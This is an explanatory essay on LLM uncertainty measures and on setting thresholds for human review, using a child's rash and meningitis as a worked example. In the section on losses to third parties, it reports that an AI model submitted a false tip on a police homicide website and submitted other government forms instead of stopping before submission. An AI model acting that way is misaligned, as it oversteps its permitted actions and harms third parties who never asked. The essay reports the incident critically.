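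A model can also be consistent across related prompts and still be wrong. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured how consistently models applied the same concept across such prompts. In its medical case study, the more consistent models were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had confirmed, even after accounting for the models' benchmark scores.

When all the sampled answers agree but are wrong, neither measure can detect the error from the sample alone, but a measure over decisions can make better use of outside information. In the women's health study, specialists judged one in ten unanimous answers wrong. Suppose the same held for rashes, and one in five of those wrong answers missed meningitis. The chance of meningitis would then be 2%, the parent should see a doctor, and the EVPI would be 9.8. Entropy is zero for every unanimous answer, and knowing the overall error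 rate doesn't help rank one above another. A measure over decisions also accounts for losses, so it still ranks an answer about a rash above an answer about a detective novel.

### Asking other models

One way to look beyond the sample is to ask models that other companies have trained. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, measure how much further a model's answers are from those of a group of models than from each other:

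$$\text{EU}=\mathbb{E}\left[1-s(r,q)\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[1-s(r,r')\right]$$

Here $r$ and $r'$ are two answers from the model under test, $q$ is an answer from a model picked at random from the group, and $s$ is the similarity in meaning between two answers. EU is epistemic uncertainty, which here means doubt about whether this is the right model to rely on. The first term is the total uncertainty.

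Suppose the model under test always names Dickens. It is one of a group of five models, two of which always name Dickens and three of which always name Collins. If similarity is 1 for the same name and 0 for different names, the first term is 0.6 and the second is 0. The disagreement is then 0.6, although the model's own answers never vary.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested this on five small open models and ten tasks, including trivia, translation and summaries. To keep the number of answers equal, they compared two answers from each of the five models with ten answers from one. On every task, total uncertainty detected errors better, on average, than variation within one model. The AUROC rose by 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and by 0.13 on translation. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, it rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for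 Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The method works best when a question has one correct answer, because the models' correct answers then match while their wrong answers usually differ. It helps less when many different answers are acceptable, as with summaries, and it fails when the models share an error. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, the researchers discarded the most uncertain fifth of the answers. Of the remaining answers, 73% were correct when they used total uncertainty and 75% when they used only the variation among one model's answers. They attribute the weak results on this set to the variety of valid answers, but shared misconceptions may also have contributed.

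The models also have to differ enough for their disagreement to reveal errors. Taparia and colleagues made five versions of a single model by giving it slightly different extra training. Disagreement among these versions predicted errors on TriviaQA no better than chance (AUROC 0.50), probably because they had all learned the same things in their original training.

Disagreement between models suits a measure over meanings, which only has to signal that something may be wrong. The parent needs to know what the other models answered. If two of five models name meningitis, the parent should probably see a doctor, but if those two name another mild virus, care at home is still best. The disagreement score could be the same in both cases. The parent also needs some record of how often such minorities are right, because two models in five naming meningitis does not mean there is a 40% chance of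 it.

### Answers missing from a small sample

The model may be able to give the right answer and yet not give it in the sample. If it gives an answer with probability $p$, the chance that the answer is missing from $n$ samples is

$$(1-p)^n$$

Ten samples miss the 5% answer in case B about 60% of the time, and it takes 59 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it. If the answer's probability were 1 in 91, the parent's switching point, it would take 272.

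We can compare what this does to the two measures by working out every possible result of drawing ten samples in case B and averaging:

| | True value | Average from ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.29 bits | 0.21 bits |
| EVPI | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| Expected loss for a parent who acts on the estimate | 14.5 | 35.8 |

The entropy estimate is about a quarter too low, and the EVPI estimate is nearly two thirds too low. The error in entropy does little harm when the aim is to find answers likely to be wrong. "Mild virus" is right 95% of the time, so it belongs near the bottom of a list of answers to check, whether its score is 0.29 bits or zero.

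The parent loses much more, because they would stay at home based on the 60% of samples that omit meningitis. Missing answers therefore distort a measure over decisions far more than a measure over meanings. The distortion is greatest when the missing answers are rare and serious, which are the ones a measure over decisions is meant to take into account.

### Estimating what the sample left out

Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they have caught. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, apply their methods to meaning classes. The semantic alphabet size is the number of classes a model could produce, including those not in the sample. A standard estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

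$$\widehat{|S|}=\frac{kn}{n-f_1}$$

where $n$ is the number of answers, $k$ is the number of classes seen and $f_1$ is the number of classes seen only once. Many classes with a single answer suggest that there are more to find. The ten answers about the cancer drug sotorasib fell into classes of six, three and one, so the estimate is 30/9, or 3.3 classes.

The formula divides by zero if every answer has a different meaning. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine it with another estimate, based on how strongly the answers entail one another, and use the result to correct semantic entropy. They tested the correction on five models and four sets of questions, using the semantic entropy from 100 samples as the true value. With ten samples, the uncorrected estimate was usually too low, and the corrected one had the smallest average squared error for all 20 combinations of model and question set.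 On a set of biomedical questions, the correction reduced this error from 1.6–2.0 to 0.7–0.8.

The estimated number of classes also detected wrong answers better than semantic entropy did, even without the class probabilities. But the Good–Turing formula relies on rare answers that appear in the sample. If all ten answers name a mild virus, no class contains exactly one answer, and the estimate is one class. The estimate therefore gives no warning in the 60% of samples where the parent most needs one.

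Evidential Semantic Entropy, the method of Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues, can give a warning even then, because it uses token probabilities. Their example question is whose coronation William Walton's march *Crown Imperial* was for. The sampled answers name George VI, Edward VIII, "Queen Elizabeth" and "Queen Elizabeth II". These answers have a total probability of 0.8 in one scenario and 0.4 in another. Ordinary semantic entropy is 1.55 bits in both scenarios, because it rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

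The new method keeps the missing probability and divides it equally among the meanings already seen and "some other answer". It also divides the probability of the vague answer "Queen Elizabeth" between Elizabeth II and any other Queen Elizabeth. The result is 1.83 bits when 0.2 of the probability is missing and 2.20 bits when 0.6 is missing.

The same calculation gives different scores to questions whose sampled answers all agree. For Sergeant Cuff, about 0.2 of the probability was missing. The calculation assigns half of that to "some other answer", which gives a score of 0.47 bits. For another question, which the model correctly answered with the astronomical term "albedo", only 0.1 was missing and the score was 0.28 bits. Ordinary semantic entropy was zero for both.

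The new measure beat each of seven others significantly more often than not across 40 combinations of models and question sets, with five samples per question. Its gains over semantic entropy were small. For example, AUROC rose from 0.786 to 0.804 for the instruction-trained Falcon 40B on TriviaQA. The method requires access to token probabilities and works only for short answers, because the sampled wordings of a long answer account for almost none of the total probability.

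These corrections help a measure over meanings more than a measure over decisions. Calculating entropy requires only the probability of "some other answer", but to assign a loss, the parent needs to know whether that answer is meningitis or another mild illness. The parent would do better to ask the model about meningitis directly than to wait for it to appear in a sample.

### What another sample is worth

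A laboratory test result depends on the child's illness, while another sampled answer depends only on the model and the prompt. Another sample gives a more precise estimate of how often the model names meningitis, but this helps the parent only if that frequency is evidence about the child's illness.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) separates two assumptions behind the usual practice. The first, which the paper calls sampling faithfulness, is that an answer's sampling frequency equals the model's confidence in it. The second is that this confidence is calibrated.

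Suppose a model is asked about children with a certain rash. For half of them, it names meningitis in 10% of its answers, and for the other half it never does. The overall chance of meningitis is 5%. A parent who doesn't yet know which group their child is in could find out by sampling many answers.

If the model is calibrated, the chance of meningitis is 10% in the first group and zero in the second. Parents in the first group see a doctor, with an expected loss of 19, and those in the second stay at home, with a loss of 0. The average loss is 9.5, compared with 14.5 without the samples, so the expected value of sample information (EVSI) is 5. If the model's frequencies are unrelated to the illness, the chance of meningitis is 5% in both groups. Parents who trust the samples then have an average loss of 32.25, because half wrongly stay at home. The EVSI is zero for parents who know that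 the frequencies are uninformative, however many samples they draw.

The frequencies also depend on the temperature setting. If a single token decides between the two illnesses, a 5% chance of naming meningitis at a temperature of 1 becomes 0.3% at 0.5 and 19% at 2. The parent should stay at home at 0.3% and see a doctor at 5%, although nothing about the child has changed. A measure over decisions therefore requires accurate probabilities. Lowering the temperature also reduces semantic entropy, but it does so for all questions, so their ranking by entropy may change little.

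*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that models with only their initial training, even small ones, are well calibrated over meanings. Later training to follow instructions can break this calibration, as can letting a model reason before it answers, and most people use models with both. On TriviaQA, Taparia and colleagues found that even the questions with the least variation in answers had a failure rate of 17%. The parent could value another sample as they would a medical test only if they knew how often the model's answers had matched confirmed diagnoses in similar cases.

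### Whether the probabilities fit together

Probabilities that contradict one another can't all be right, so researchers can find some faults without knowing the true answers. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats this kind of consistency as a condition for interpreting a model's outputs as probabilities, and sets out tests for it using forecasts.

Matta and colleagues tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that need two facts, then supplied the first fact and asked only for the second. The second question should be easier, but in 31% of cases the model's answers agreed with one another less often than before. Matta and colleagues regard these cases as violations of the laws of probability, but some may be consistent with those laws. A model that always attributes *Crown Imperial* to Elgar will give Elgar's year of birth every time someone asks when the work's composer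 was born. If told that the composer was Walton, it may give several different years without contradicting itself.

Agreement also changed by 0.163 on average when Matta and colleagues rephrased a question without changing its meaning. Part of this change is chance, since two sets of 16 answers with a true agreement rate of 80% would differ by about 0.11 on average. But even a small real shift matters to a parent whose best action changes at 1.1%.

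A model whose answer changes when a question is reworded may not know the answer. Taparia and colleagues had a model write five paraphrases of each question, took its most probable answer to each, and calculated the semantic entropy of the five answers. For Gemma 3 27B on TriviaQA, this detected errors with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.64 for repeated answers to the original wording. With Llama 3 8B, repeating the original question worked slightly better. Neither method worked well on GSM8K's math word problems.

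For decisions, the model's probabilities must also match its choices. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability reflected all the model's information about the patient, also knowing the decision would not help predict whether the patient was ill. It did help, but only slightly for the strongest models.

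*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests whether a single number can account for a model's answers to 16 prompts about the same case. The prompts asked for probabilities or for decisions, such as whether to test a patient for kidney disease. For the strongest models, a number inferred from some answers predicted the others well. A single stated probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of the number inferred from all the other answers.

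They also described the same choice as a probability threshold, as the relative cost of two mistakes, and as a bet. Weaker models often required a higher probability before accepting the bet, while GPT-5.6 Terra came close to following the instructions in all three forms. This supports asking strong models directly for the chance of a rare illness. But the lowest threshold in the experiment was 5%, well above the parent's 1.1%. A model can also give consistent answers that are wrong.

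Stated probabilities also vary from run to run. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several lines of reasoning about each case, then asked for a probability several times after each one. About half of the variation came from differences between the lines of reasoning. Repeating only the final question would therefore miss much of the uncertainty, so the model should write new reasoning for each sample.

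### Different causes need different remedies

So far we have treated variation as a sign that the model lacks knowledge. It can also mean that the question is unclear or that several answers are correct. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, built a dataset to separate these causes, with 539 questions of each kind. Each cause calls for a different response:

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
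|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Who created Sergeant Cuff? | Look it up, ask someone else or decline to answer |
| Several correct answers | Name an animal that lives in the desert. | Give one answer or offer a choice |
| Unclear question | When was that building constructed? | Ask which building |

In tests of three open models with up to 14 billion parameters, measures of uncertainty tracked the quality of answers best when each question had one correct answer, and less well when a question had several or was unclear. No single method was best throughout.

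Legitimate variety is a bigger problem for a measure over meanings than for one over decisions. Ten answers that name ten different desert animals have the maximum semantic entropy, as do the ten different reasons for saying that the Earth is round. If the user needs only one correct example, every answer has a loss of zero, and the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is also zero. Assigning these losses requires knowing what the user wants, since someone writing a list of desert animals would want all ten.

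Both measures can fail when a question is unclear. The models in the experiment rarely asked for clarification and usually picked one interpretation. If a model picks the same one every time, the samples agree and neither measure detects a problem. An assistant that calculates the value of asking a question, like the one built by Dong and colleagues, can avoid this failure only if its list of possibilities includes the other interpretations.

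Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, propose defining each kind of uncertainty by what would reduce it. For a possible piece of information $C$, such as a clarification or a retrieved document, they calculate the expected fall in the entropy of the answer $Y$:

$$I(Y;C\mid x)=H(Y\mid x)-\mathbb{E}_{C}\left[H(Y\mid x,C)\right]$$

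Suppose a model is asked how long cooked rice keeps. Half of its answers are four days, for rice in a fridge, and the other half are two months, for rice in a freezer. The entropy of these answers is 1 bit, and asking the user where the rice is stored would reduce it to zero. If the model still gave both answers equally often after being told the rice was in the fridge, asking would not reduce the entropy, and the assistant should look up the answer instead.

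The formula identifies which remedy would settle the answer, but not whether settling it is worth the effort.

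## Where to set the threshold for human review

An organisation that uses an uncertainty measure has to pick a review threshold, the level above which a person checks an answer before anyone acts on it. Users of semantic entropy usually base the threshold on an error rate or on the number of answers their reviewers can check. In decision theory, the threshold depends on the loss a review would prevent.

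### Tuning a cut-off on semantic entropy

If reviewers have time for a tenth of all answers, the simplest method is to send them the tenth with the highest entropy. The developer can instead choose a tolerable error rate, run the model on questions with known answers, and find the highest cut-off that keeps the error rate among accepted answers within that limit.

A cut-off can pass this check by luck. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, therefore add a safety margin. In the simpler of their two versions, a cut-off passes if

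$$\frac{\text{errors}}{n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\gamma)}{2n}}\le\alpha$$

where $n$ is the number of accepted answers, $\alpha$ is the target error rate, and $\gamma$ is the chance of underestimating the true rate that the developer will tolerate. With 1,000 accepted answers and $\gamma$ at 5%, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. A cut-off with 60 errors then passes a 10% target, and one with 80 errors fails.

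Dong and Shinnou tested the method with semantic entropy on seven open models and also tried a tighter margin. Llama 3.1 8B got 11.5% of the TriviaQA questions wrong. With a 5% target and the tighter margin, the system accepted 72% of its answers, and 4.2% of those were wrong. Vicuna 7B got 41% of the questions wrong on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, and no cut-off met the 5% target in any of 100 random splits of the data.

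The guarantee is less secure in the experiments than in the proof. The proof divides the tolerated chance of failure among all the cut-offs tried. The experiments skip this division and use a shortcut that is valid only if the search stops at the first cut-off that fails, but the published algorithm keeps searching. With Vicuna 13B on CommonsenseQA, the method found a cut-off for the 5% target in 14 of 100 splits, and the error rate in those splits averaged 5.5%.

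Even a sound guarantee of this kind counts every error equally. Suppose a chatbot answers "mild virus" to the parents of 1,000 children like the one in case B, and 50 of the answers are wrong. The 5% error rate meets the target, but if all the parents stay at home, the total loss is 50,000. If 50 of 1,000 trivia answers are wrong, with a loss of 1 each, the error rate is the same but the total loss is only 50.

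### Chow's rule

Estienne and colleagues trace the decision-theoretic approach to Chow's 1957 paper on character recognition. A machine that reads characters can either decide what a character is or pass it to a person. If it decides for itself, the lowest expected loss it can achieve is the Bayes risk. If it refers the character, the loss is the cost of referral, $c$. It should therefore refer when

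$$\min_a\sum_z p(z)\,\ell(a,z)>c$$

With exact-match loss, this is the accept-or-reject rule behind ECUAS. If the penalty for a referral is 0.1, for example, the machine should refer every character it is less than 90% sure of. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the penalty depend on the case $x$ and writes it as $c(x)$.

Unlike an entropy cut-off, Chow's rule can take account of consequences. With the parent's losses and a loss of 10 for referral, it refers case B but not case A, because the Bayes risk is 14.5 in case B and 0 in case A.

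### What a reviewer would change

Referring case B is a mistake. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes the standard model, in which abstaining incurs only the loss from the referral itself. This suits character recognition, since a person can usually read the character and no further loss remains. But a reviewer who correctly identifies meningitis doesn't cure it, so the unavoidable expected loss of 5 remains in case B.

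The full loss from referral is the cost of the review plus the expected loss of the best action after it. Writing $y$ for the reviewer's opinion, the system should refer when

$$\min_a\sum_z p(z)\,\ell(a,z)\;>\;c+\sum_y p(y)\,\min_a\sum_z p(z\mid y)\,\ell(a,z)$$

When the last sum is moved to the left, the left side becomes the expected value of sample information (EVSI), so the rule is to refer a case when the reviewer's EVSI exceeds the cost of review.

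For a perfect reviewer, the EVSI equals the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), which is 9.5 in case B, so a review that costs 10 isn't worth it. Chow's rule gives the same answer if the referral cost includes the unavoidable loss of 5 that remains after review, because the expected loss without review is 14.5, which is less than the total of 15 with it. The two rules disagree only when the referral cost leaves out that remaining loss.

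At a cost of 10, no probability of meningitis would justify a review, since the EVPI never rises above 9.9. The review would cost as much as the visit to the doctor that it might spare the family. The table shows what happens if it costs 5:

| Chance of meningitis | Bayes risk | EVPI | Chow's rule with a cost of 5 | Reviewer's value above 5 | Entropy above 0.5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.9 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
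| 1.1% | 11.0 | 9.9 | Refer | Refer | Accept |
| 5% | 14.5 | 9.5 | Refer | Refer | Accept |
| 20% | 28 | 8 | Refer | Refer | Refer |
| 90% | 91 | 1 | Refer | Accept | Accept |

If it ignores what happens afterwards, Chow's rule sends the child with a 90% chance of meningitis to human review, though that child should go straight to a doctor. The entropy cut-off fails to send two children for whom a review is worth nearly twice its cost.

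The values in the table assume that the parent would take the best action even without a review. If the parent would instead follow the answer "mild virus" and stay at home, a perfect review is worth 45, so the system should refer case B even if a review costs 10. Changing the chatbot's advice to "see a doctor" would be better still, because it achieves most of that gain without a reviewer. An organisation should check that it is giving the best available answers before it sets a review threshold.

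### Acting, asking and waiting

If consulting a perfect reviewer carries a loss of 5, this question has two thresholds for the chance of meningitis. The parent should stay at home if the chance is below about 0.6%, consult the reviewer if it is between 0.6% and 50%, and see a doctor if it is above 50%.

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, found the same pattern in LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft Outlook. LookOut read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then fill in a calendar appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

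Suppose the losses are as follows, with invented numbers:

| LookOut's action | Loss if the user wants an appointment | Loss if not |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in the appointment | 0 | 10 |
| Ask | 1 | 2 |
| Wait | 5 | 0 |

If $p$ is the probability that the user wants an appointment, the expected losses are $10(1-p)$ for acting, $2-p$ for asking and $5p$ for waiting. Waiting is best when $p$ is below 33%, asking between 33% and 89%, and acting above 89%. These thresholds change with the situation. An unwanted window is more annoying to someone concentrating on other work, so acting requires a higher probability.

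Horvitz's LookOut let users enter the two thresholds themselves, so the software didn't have to calculate expected losses every time. But Horvitz pointed out that a threshold set directly still implies a set of values. Someone who sets the threshold for acting at 89% is judging an unwanted appointment to be much worse than an unnecessary question, even if they never write down the losses.

LookOut could also do only part of the task. If it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the user the relevant week. A chatbot can similarly answer "probably a virus, but see a doctor today if the rash doesn't fade when pressed", which may prevent much of the loss without a human review.

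### Stated confidence targets

A developer can also train the model itself to decide when to hold back. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests encourage guessing, because "I don't know" scores no better than a wrong answer. They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in each question. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. For a model with probability $q$ of being right, the expected score from answering is

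$$q-(1-q)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score from answering is positive only when the model's confidence, $q$, is greater than the target, $t$, so the model should answer only then. A target of 50% gives a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, and a target of 90% gives a penalty of 9. The proposal is equivalent to Chow's rule when referring a question to a human loses $1-t$ for every 1 lost on a wrong answer.

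Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty might reflect real harm, but call this impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. Developers can agree on an explicit target, even if it is somewhat arbitrary. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that the scheme does not distinguish large errors from small ones.

That omission matters a great deal for the child's rash. The parent should see a doctor once the chance of meningitis is above 1.1%, so the answer "mild virus" needs a target of 98.9%, with a penalty of 90, while "this may need a doctor" needs almost no confidence. A single target for the question can't express both requirements, and a target of 90% would let the model answer "mild virus" in case B.

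Getting a model to follow a stated target has also proved difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why an earlier attempt produced a model that behaved the same way whatever the target. The usual training method compares several answers to one question and divides the differences in score by their standard deviation. When the group has only two different scores, the division cancels out the size of the penalty, so a target of 90% has the same effect on training as one of 50%.

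They removed the division and scaled down the scores for high targets so that very large penalties would not make training unstable. Averaged over eight question sets, the resulting 4-billion-parameter model declined about 19% of questions at a target of 10% and 49% at a target of 90%, while its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

At the highest target, average accuracy was still nine percentage points below what the user had asked for. The training targets went no higher than 90%, far short of the 98.9% the parent needs. An organisation would have to measure the model's accuracy at each target before using that target as a review threshold.

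### Guarantees on the average loss

Conformal methods use past cases with known outcomes to give a guarantee about new cases, even if the model's own probabilities are poor. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (Daheim and Gurevych, 2026) combines such a guarantee with expected loss. In one of its tasks, a language model reviews a scientific paper without knowing what score the paper deserves. A smaller model gives each possible score a probability, and the conformal step keeps a set of scores meant to contain the right one at least 95% of the time. The system writes 64 reviews and picks the one with the highest expected usefulness over the scores in that set. A more cautious version picks the review that is most useful in the worst case across those scores.

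With Mistral Small 3.2 and papers from a machine-learning conference, choosing by expected usefulness raised the rating for practical advice from 1.92 to 2.26 on a scale from 1 to 4. The result was the same without the conformal step, which mainly reduced the number of calculations. The cautious version reached 2.13. The second task was replying to a pupil who had made a mistake in mathematics. Ordinary replies had an average rating of 0.858, compared with 0.892 for those with the highest expected usefulness and 0.809 for the cautious choices. The sets of teaching strategies were so wide that they often included poor ones, such as giving away the solution, and preparing for the worst one made the replies worse.

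The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the past ones and that each has one right label. Reviewers often disagree about a paper's score, so when Daheim and Gurevych had several labels for a case, they used a variant that allows for this. For a 95% target, the variant's theoretical guarantee is only 90%.

The organisation also has to consider the losses when it chooses the level of the guarantee. At 95%, a set containing only "mild virus" is enough in case B, so both versions of the method would recommend care at home.

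Another conformal approach limits the average loss among the answers that go out without review. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, works out how many answers such a system must hold back. Let $\mu$ be the average loss over all answers, $\alpha$ the target and $M$ the largest possible loss. If a share $q$ of the answers goes out with an average loss of at most $\alpha$, then $\mu\le\alpha q+M(1-q)$, and so

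$$1-q\;\ge\;\frac{\mu-\alpha}{M-\alpha}$$

If 24% of answers are wrong and the target is 10%, reviewers must check at least 156 of every 1,000 answers, however good the measure of uncertainty is. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the same formula gives a minimum of about 7% at a 5% target, but Dong and Shinnou's system, which uses semantic entropy, held back 28%. Some of the difference comes from the safety margin, and the rest arises because semantic entropy ranks some correct answers as more doubtful than wrong ones.

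Kotte's method can use any loss with a known maximum, so it could in principle use the parent's losses, but it would need a lot of data. For 1,000 past cases in which everyone stayed at home, with a confidence level of 90% and a maximum loss of 1,000, the simplest bound adds 39 to the average loss. A bound that uses the observed variance adds about 24, which is still more than the entire expected loss of seeing a doctor. With the simplest bound, it would take about 1.5 million cases to reduce the added amount to 1.

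Even with the most successful of three bounds, Kotte could certify a threshold at strict targets for only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target. The guarantees also require new cases to come from the same source as those used to tune the threshold. When Kotte tuned a threshold on one dataset and used it on another where the average loss was above the target, the system missed the target in 14 of 16 trials. Adjusting the threshold as results came in didn't correct those failures, although it helped when conditions changed gradually. A hospital that starts serving a new group of patients would have to tune its threshold again.

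### Reviewers' mistakes and hours

A perfect reviewer who costs 2 is worth using whenever the chance of meningitis is between 0.2% and 80%. If the reviewer is right only 90% of the time, the range shrinks to between 0.4% and 7%. Above 7%, the review adds little or nothing and the parent should see a doctor anyway, because an opinion that the illness is mild would be too unreliable to justify staying at home. Less accurate reviewers should therefore get fewer cases. Organisations do the opposite when they add review as a precaution without checking how accurate it is.

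Reviewers can become less accurate when they have more cases. Suppose a reviewer checks 60 children like the one in case B and is right 90% of the time. Each review is worth 4.05, for a total of 243. If the organisation sends the reviewer 100 such cases and accuracy falls to 85% because the reviewer is rushed or tired, each review is worth about 1.3 and the total falls to about 133. Lowering the review threshold would then increase the total loss, even though more children get a review.

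Reviewers who see the model's answer first may tend to agree with it. If a reviewer always agrees, the expected value of sample information (EVSI) from their review is zero, however skilled they are. An organisation can test for this by including some answers it knows are wrong, or by asking for the reviewer's opinion before showing the model's.

When hours are limited, reviewers should start with the cases that prevent the most loss per hour. The values in this table are for a perfect reviewer, and the times are invented:

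| Case | Entropy (bits) | Value of review | Minutes needed | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child's rash, case B | 0.29 | 9.5 | 15 | 38 |
| 10% chance of a harmful drug interaction with a loss of 200 | 0.47 | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Trivia question with two equally likely answers and a loss of 1 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 2 | 15 |

A reviewer with one hour can prevent a loss of 38 by checking four rashes, 20 by checking one drug interaction, or 15 by checking thirty trivia questions. Ranking by entropy would reverse this order. Ranking by value per case would start with the drug interaction and leave no time for the rashes.

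The cost of a review therefore includes the other cases the reviewer could have checked, as well as the reviewer's pay. If there are always more rashes waiting, an hour spent on anything else costs 38. On a quiet day the same hour costs much less, so the review threshold should fall. A fixed cut-off, whether on entropy or on expected loss, doesn't change with the length of the queue.

### Irreversible actions and rare disasters

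AI agents can send messages, delete files and make payments, and some of these actions can't be undone. Suppose there is a 2% chance that an agent is about to delete the wrong file. If there is a backup, the loss is 5 for restoring the file, so the expected loss is 0.1. Without a backup, the loss is 500 and the expected loss is 10. If human review counts as a loss of 1, only the deletion without a backup should go to a person. The agent's uncertainty is the same in both cases, so a threshold based on uncertainty over meanings would send either both deletions to review or neither.

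Making an action reversible can take less effort than reviewing it. For example, an agent can move a file to a holding folder or leave an email as a draft. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) extends Horvitz's choice to such agents, which can stay silent, ask, assist or act. Assisting means offering something the user can reject, such as a draft. Staying silent also has value, because the agent may learn more before it has to commit.

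One approach treats permission as a separate requirement that no expected benefit can override. The system keeps a record of what the user has authorised, for which purpose and until when. Only a verified act of consent can change the record, so an agent may not infer permission from the user's past acceptance of similar actions.

A limit of this kind is useful when a rare disaster dominates the expected loss. If untreated meningitis had a loss of 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, the parent should see a doctor once its probability exceeded about 1 in 100,000. The parent would need about 300,000 sampled answers, none mentioning meningitis, to be 95% confident that the model names it less often than that. Even then, the parent would have learned nothing about the child's own risk, because the samples only measure how often the model names meningitis.

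With losses that large, the expected loss depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody can estimate well. An organisation that assumes a probability of 1 in 10,000 will review everything, and one that assumes 1 in 10 million will review nothing. The calculation is still correct, but it doesn't help them choose. Better estimates have to come from outside the model, such as hospital records of how often children with rashes turn out to have meningitis. Without such data, a rule that certain actions always need a person's approval at least doesn't depend on a guessed probability.

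### Losses to people who never asked

The parent bears most of the loss from a wrong answer about the child, but an agent's mistakes can harm people who have no connection with its user. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, falsely indicating that it might have information about one of them. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, as Anderson (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*. Anthropic also disclosed that a model had submitted forms to another government website instead of stopping before submission.

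Suppose the developer would lose 1 if the model left a test task unfinished, and the police would lose 30 by following up a false tip. If the calculation includes only the developer's losses, the best action is to submit the form and a review is worth nothing. If it also includes the police's losses, the best action is to stop. A decision-based measure that omits some of the people affected can therefore fail to reflect the harm. Semantic entropy would also fail to reflect it if the model filled in the form the same way every time, because the entropy would be zero.

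Developers also can't rely on third parties to correct the losses afterwards. A user who gets bad advice may complain, and the developer can then adjust the threshold. But the Philadelphia police heard from Anthropic only on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). A developer that learns only from its users' complaints will set the threshold too high for harms to third parties.

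Someone has to decide how much other people's losses count, and the developer has a financial interest in the answer. This conflict of interest is a stronger objection to measuring uncertainty over decisions than the difficulty of estimating losses exactly, because better estimates wouldn't resolve it. Leaving losses out of the measure doesn't resolve it either, because the system then gives harm to others no weight. One solution is to set minimum requirements by law.

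### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

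The Act originally scheduled these duties to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones the date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A general chatbot that answers a parent's question is not automatically high-risk.

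Article 14 requires oversight to be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, but it doesn't set a review threshold or require a person to check every answer. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. That definition fits a threshold based on consequences much better than a cut-off on entropy, which leaves out severity. The risks also include those to people other than the user.

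But the requirement applies to the design of the system as a whole, so the law does not strictly require an expected-loss calculation for each answer. A company could probably comply by setting a fixed rule for each type of use, as long as the rule was stricter where more harm was possible. Article 14 itself contains one such rule. If a system identifies a person remotely from biometric data such as their face, at least two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, however certain the system is. There are some exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

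### The case for simple fixed rules

Fixed rules are easy to explain and check. An inspector can find out in minutes whether an agent asked before submitting a form, but would need the probabilities, the losses and the reviewer's accuracy to check an EVSI calculation. A fixed rule also works when the model's probabilities are wrong. If an agent calculates the value of having its action reviewed, the same mistake that makes the action harmful may also make that value too low to trigger a review.

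A threshold can work well without being finely tuned. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 children with rashes have a 0.1% chance of meningitis and 100 have a 5% chance. The best policy is to keep the first group at home and send the second to a doctor, with a total loss of 2,350. Any threshold between 0.1% and 5% produces this policy, so the hospital would do equally well with 1% or 3%. Sending every child to a doctor would give a total loss of about 10,500, and keeping them all at home would give 5,900.

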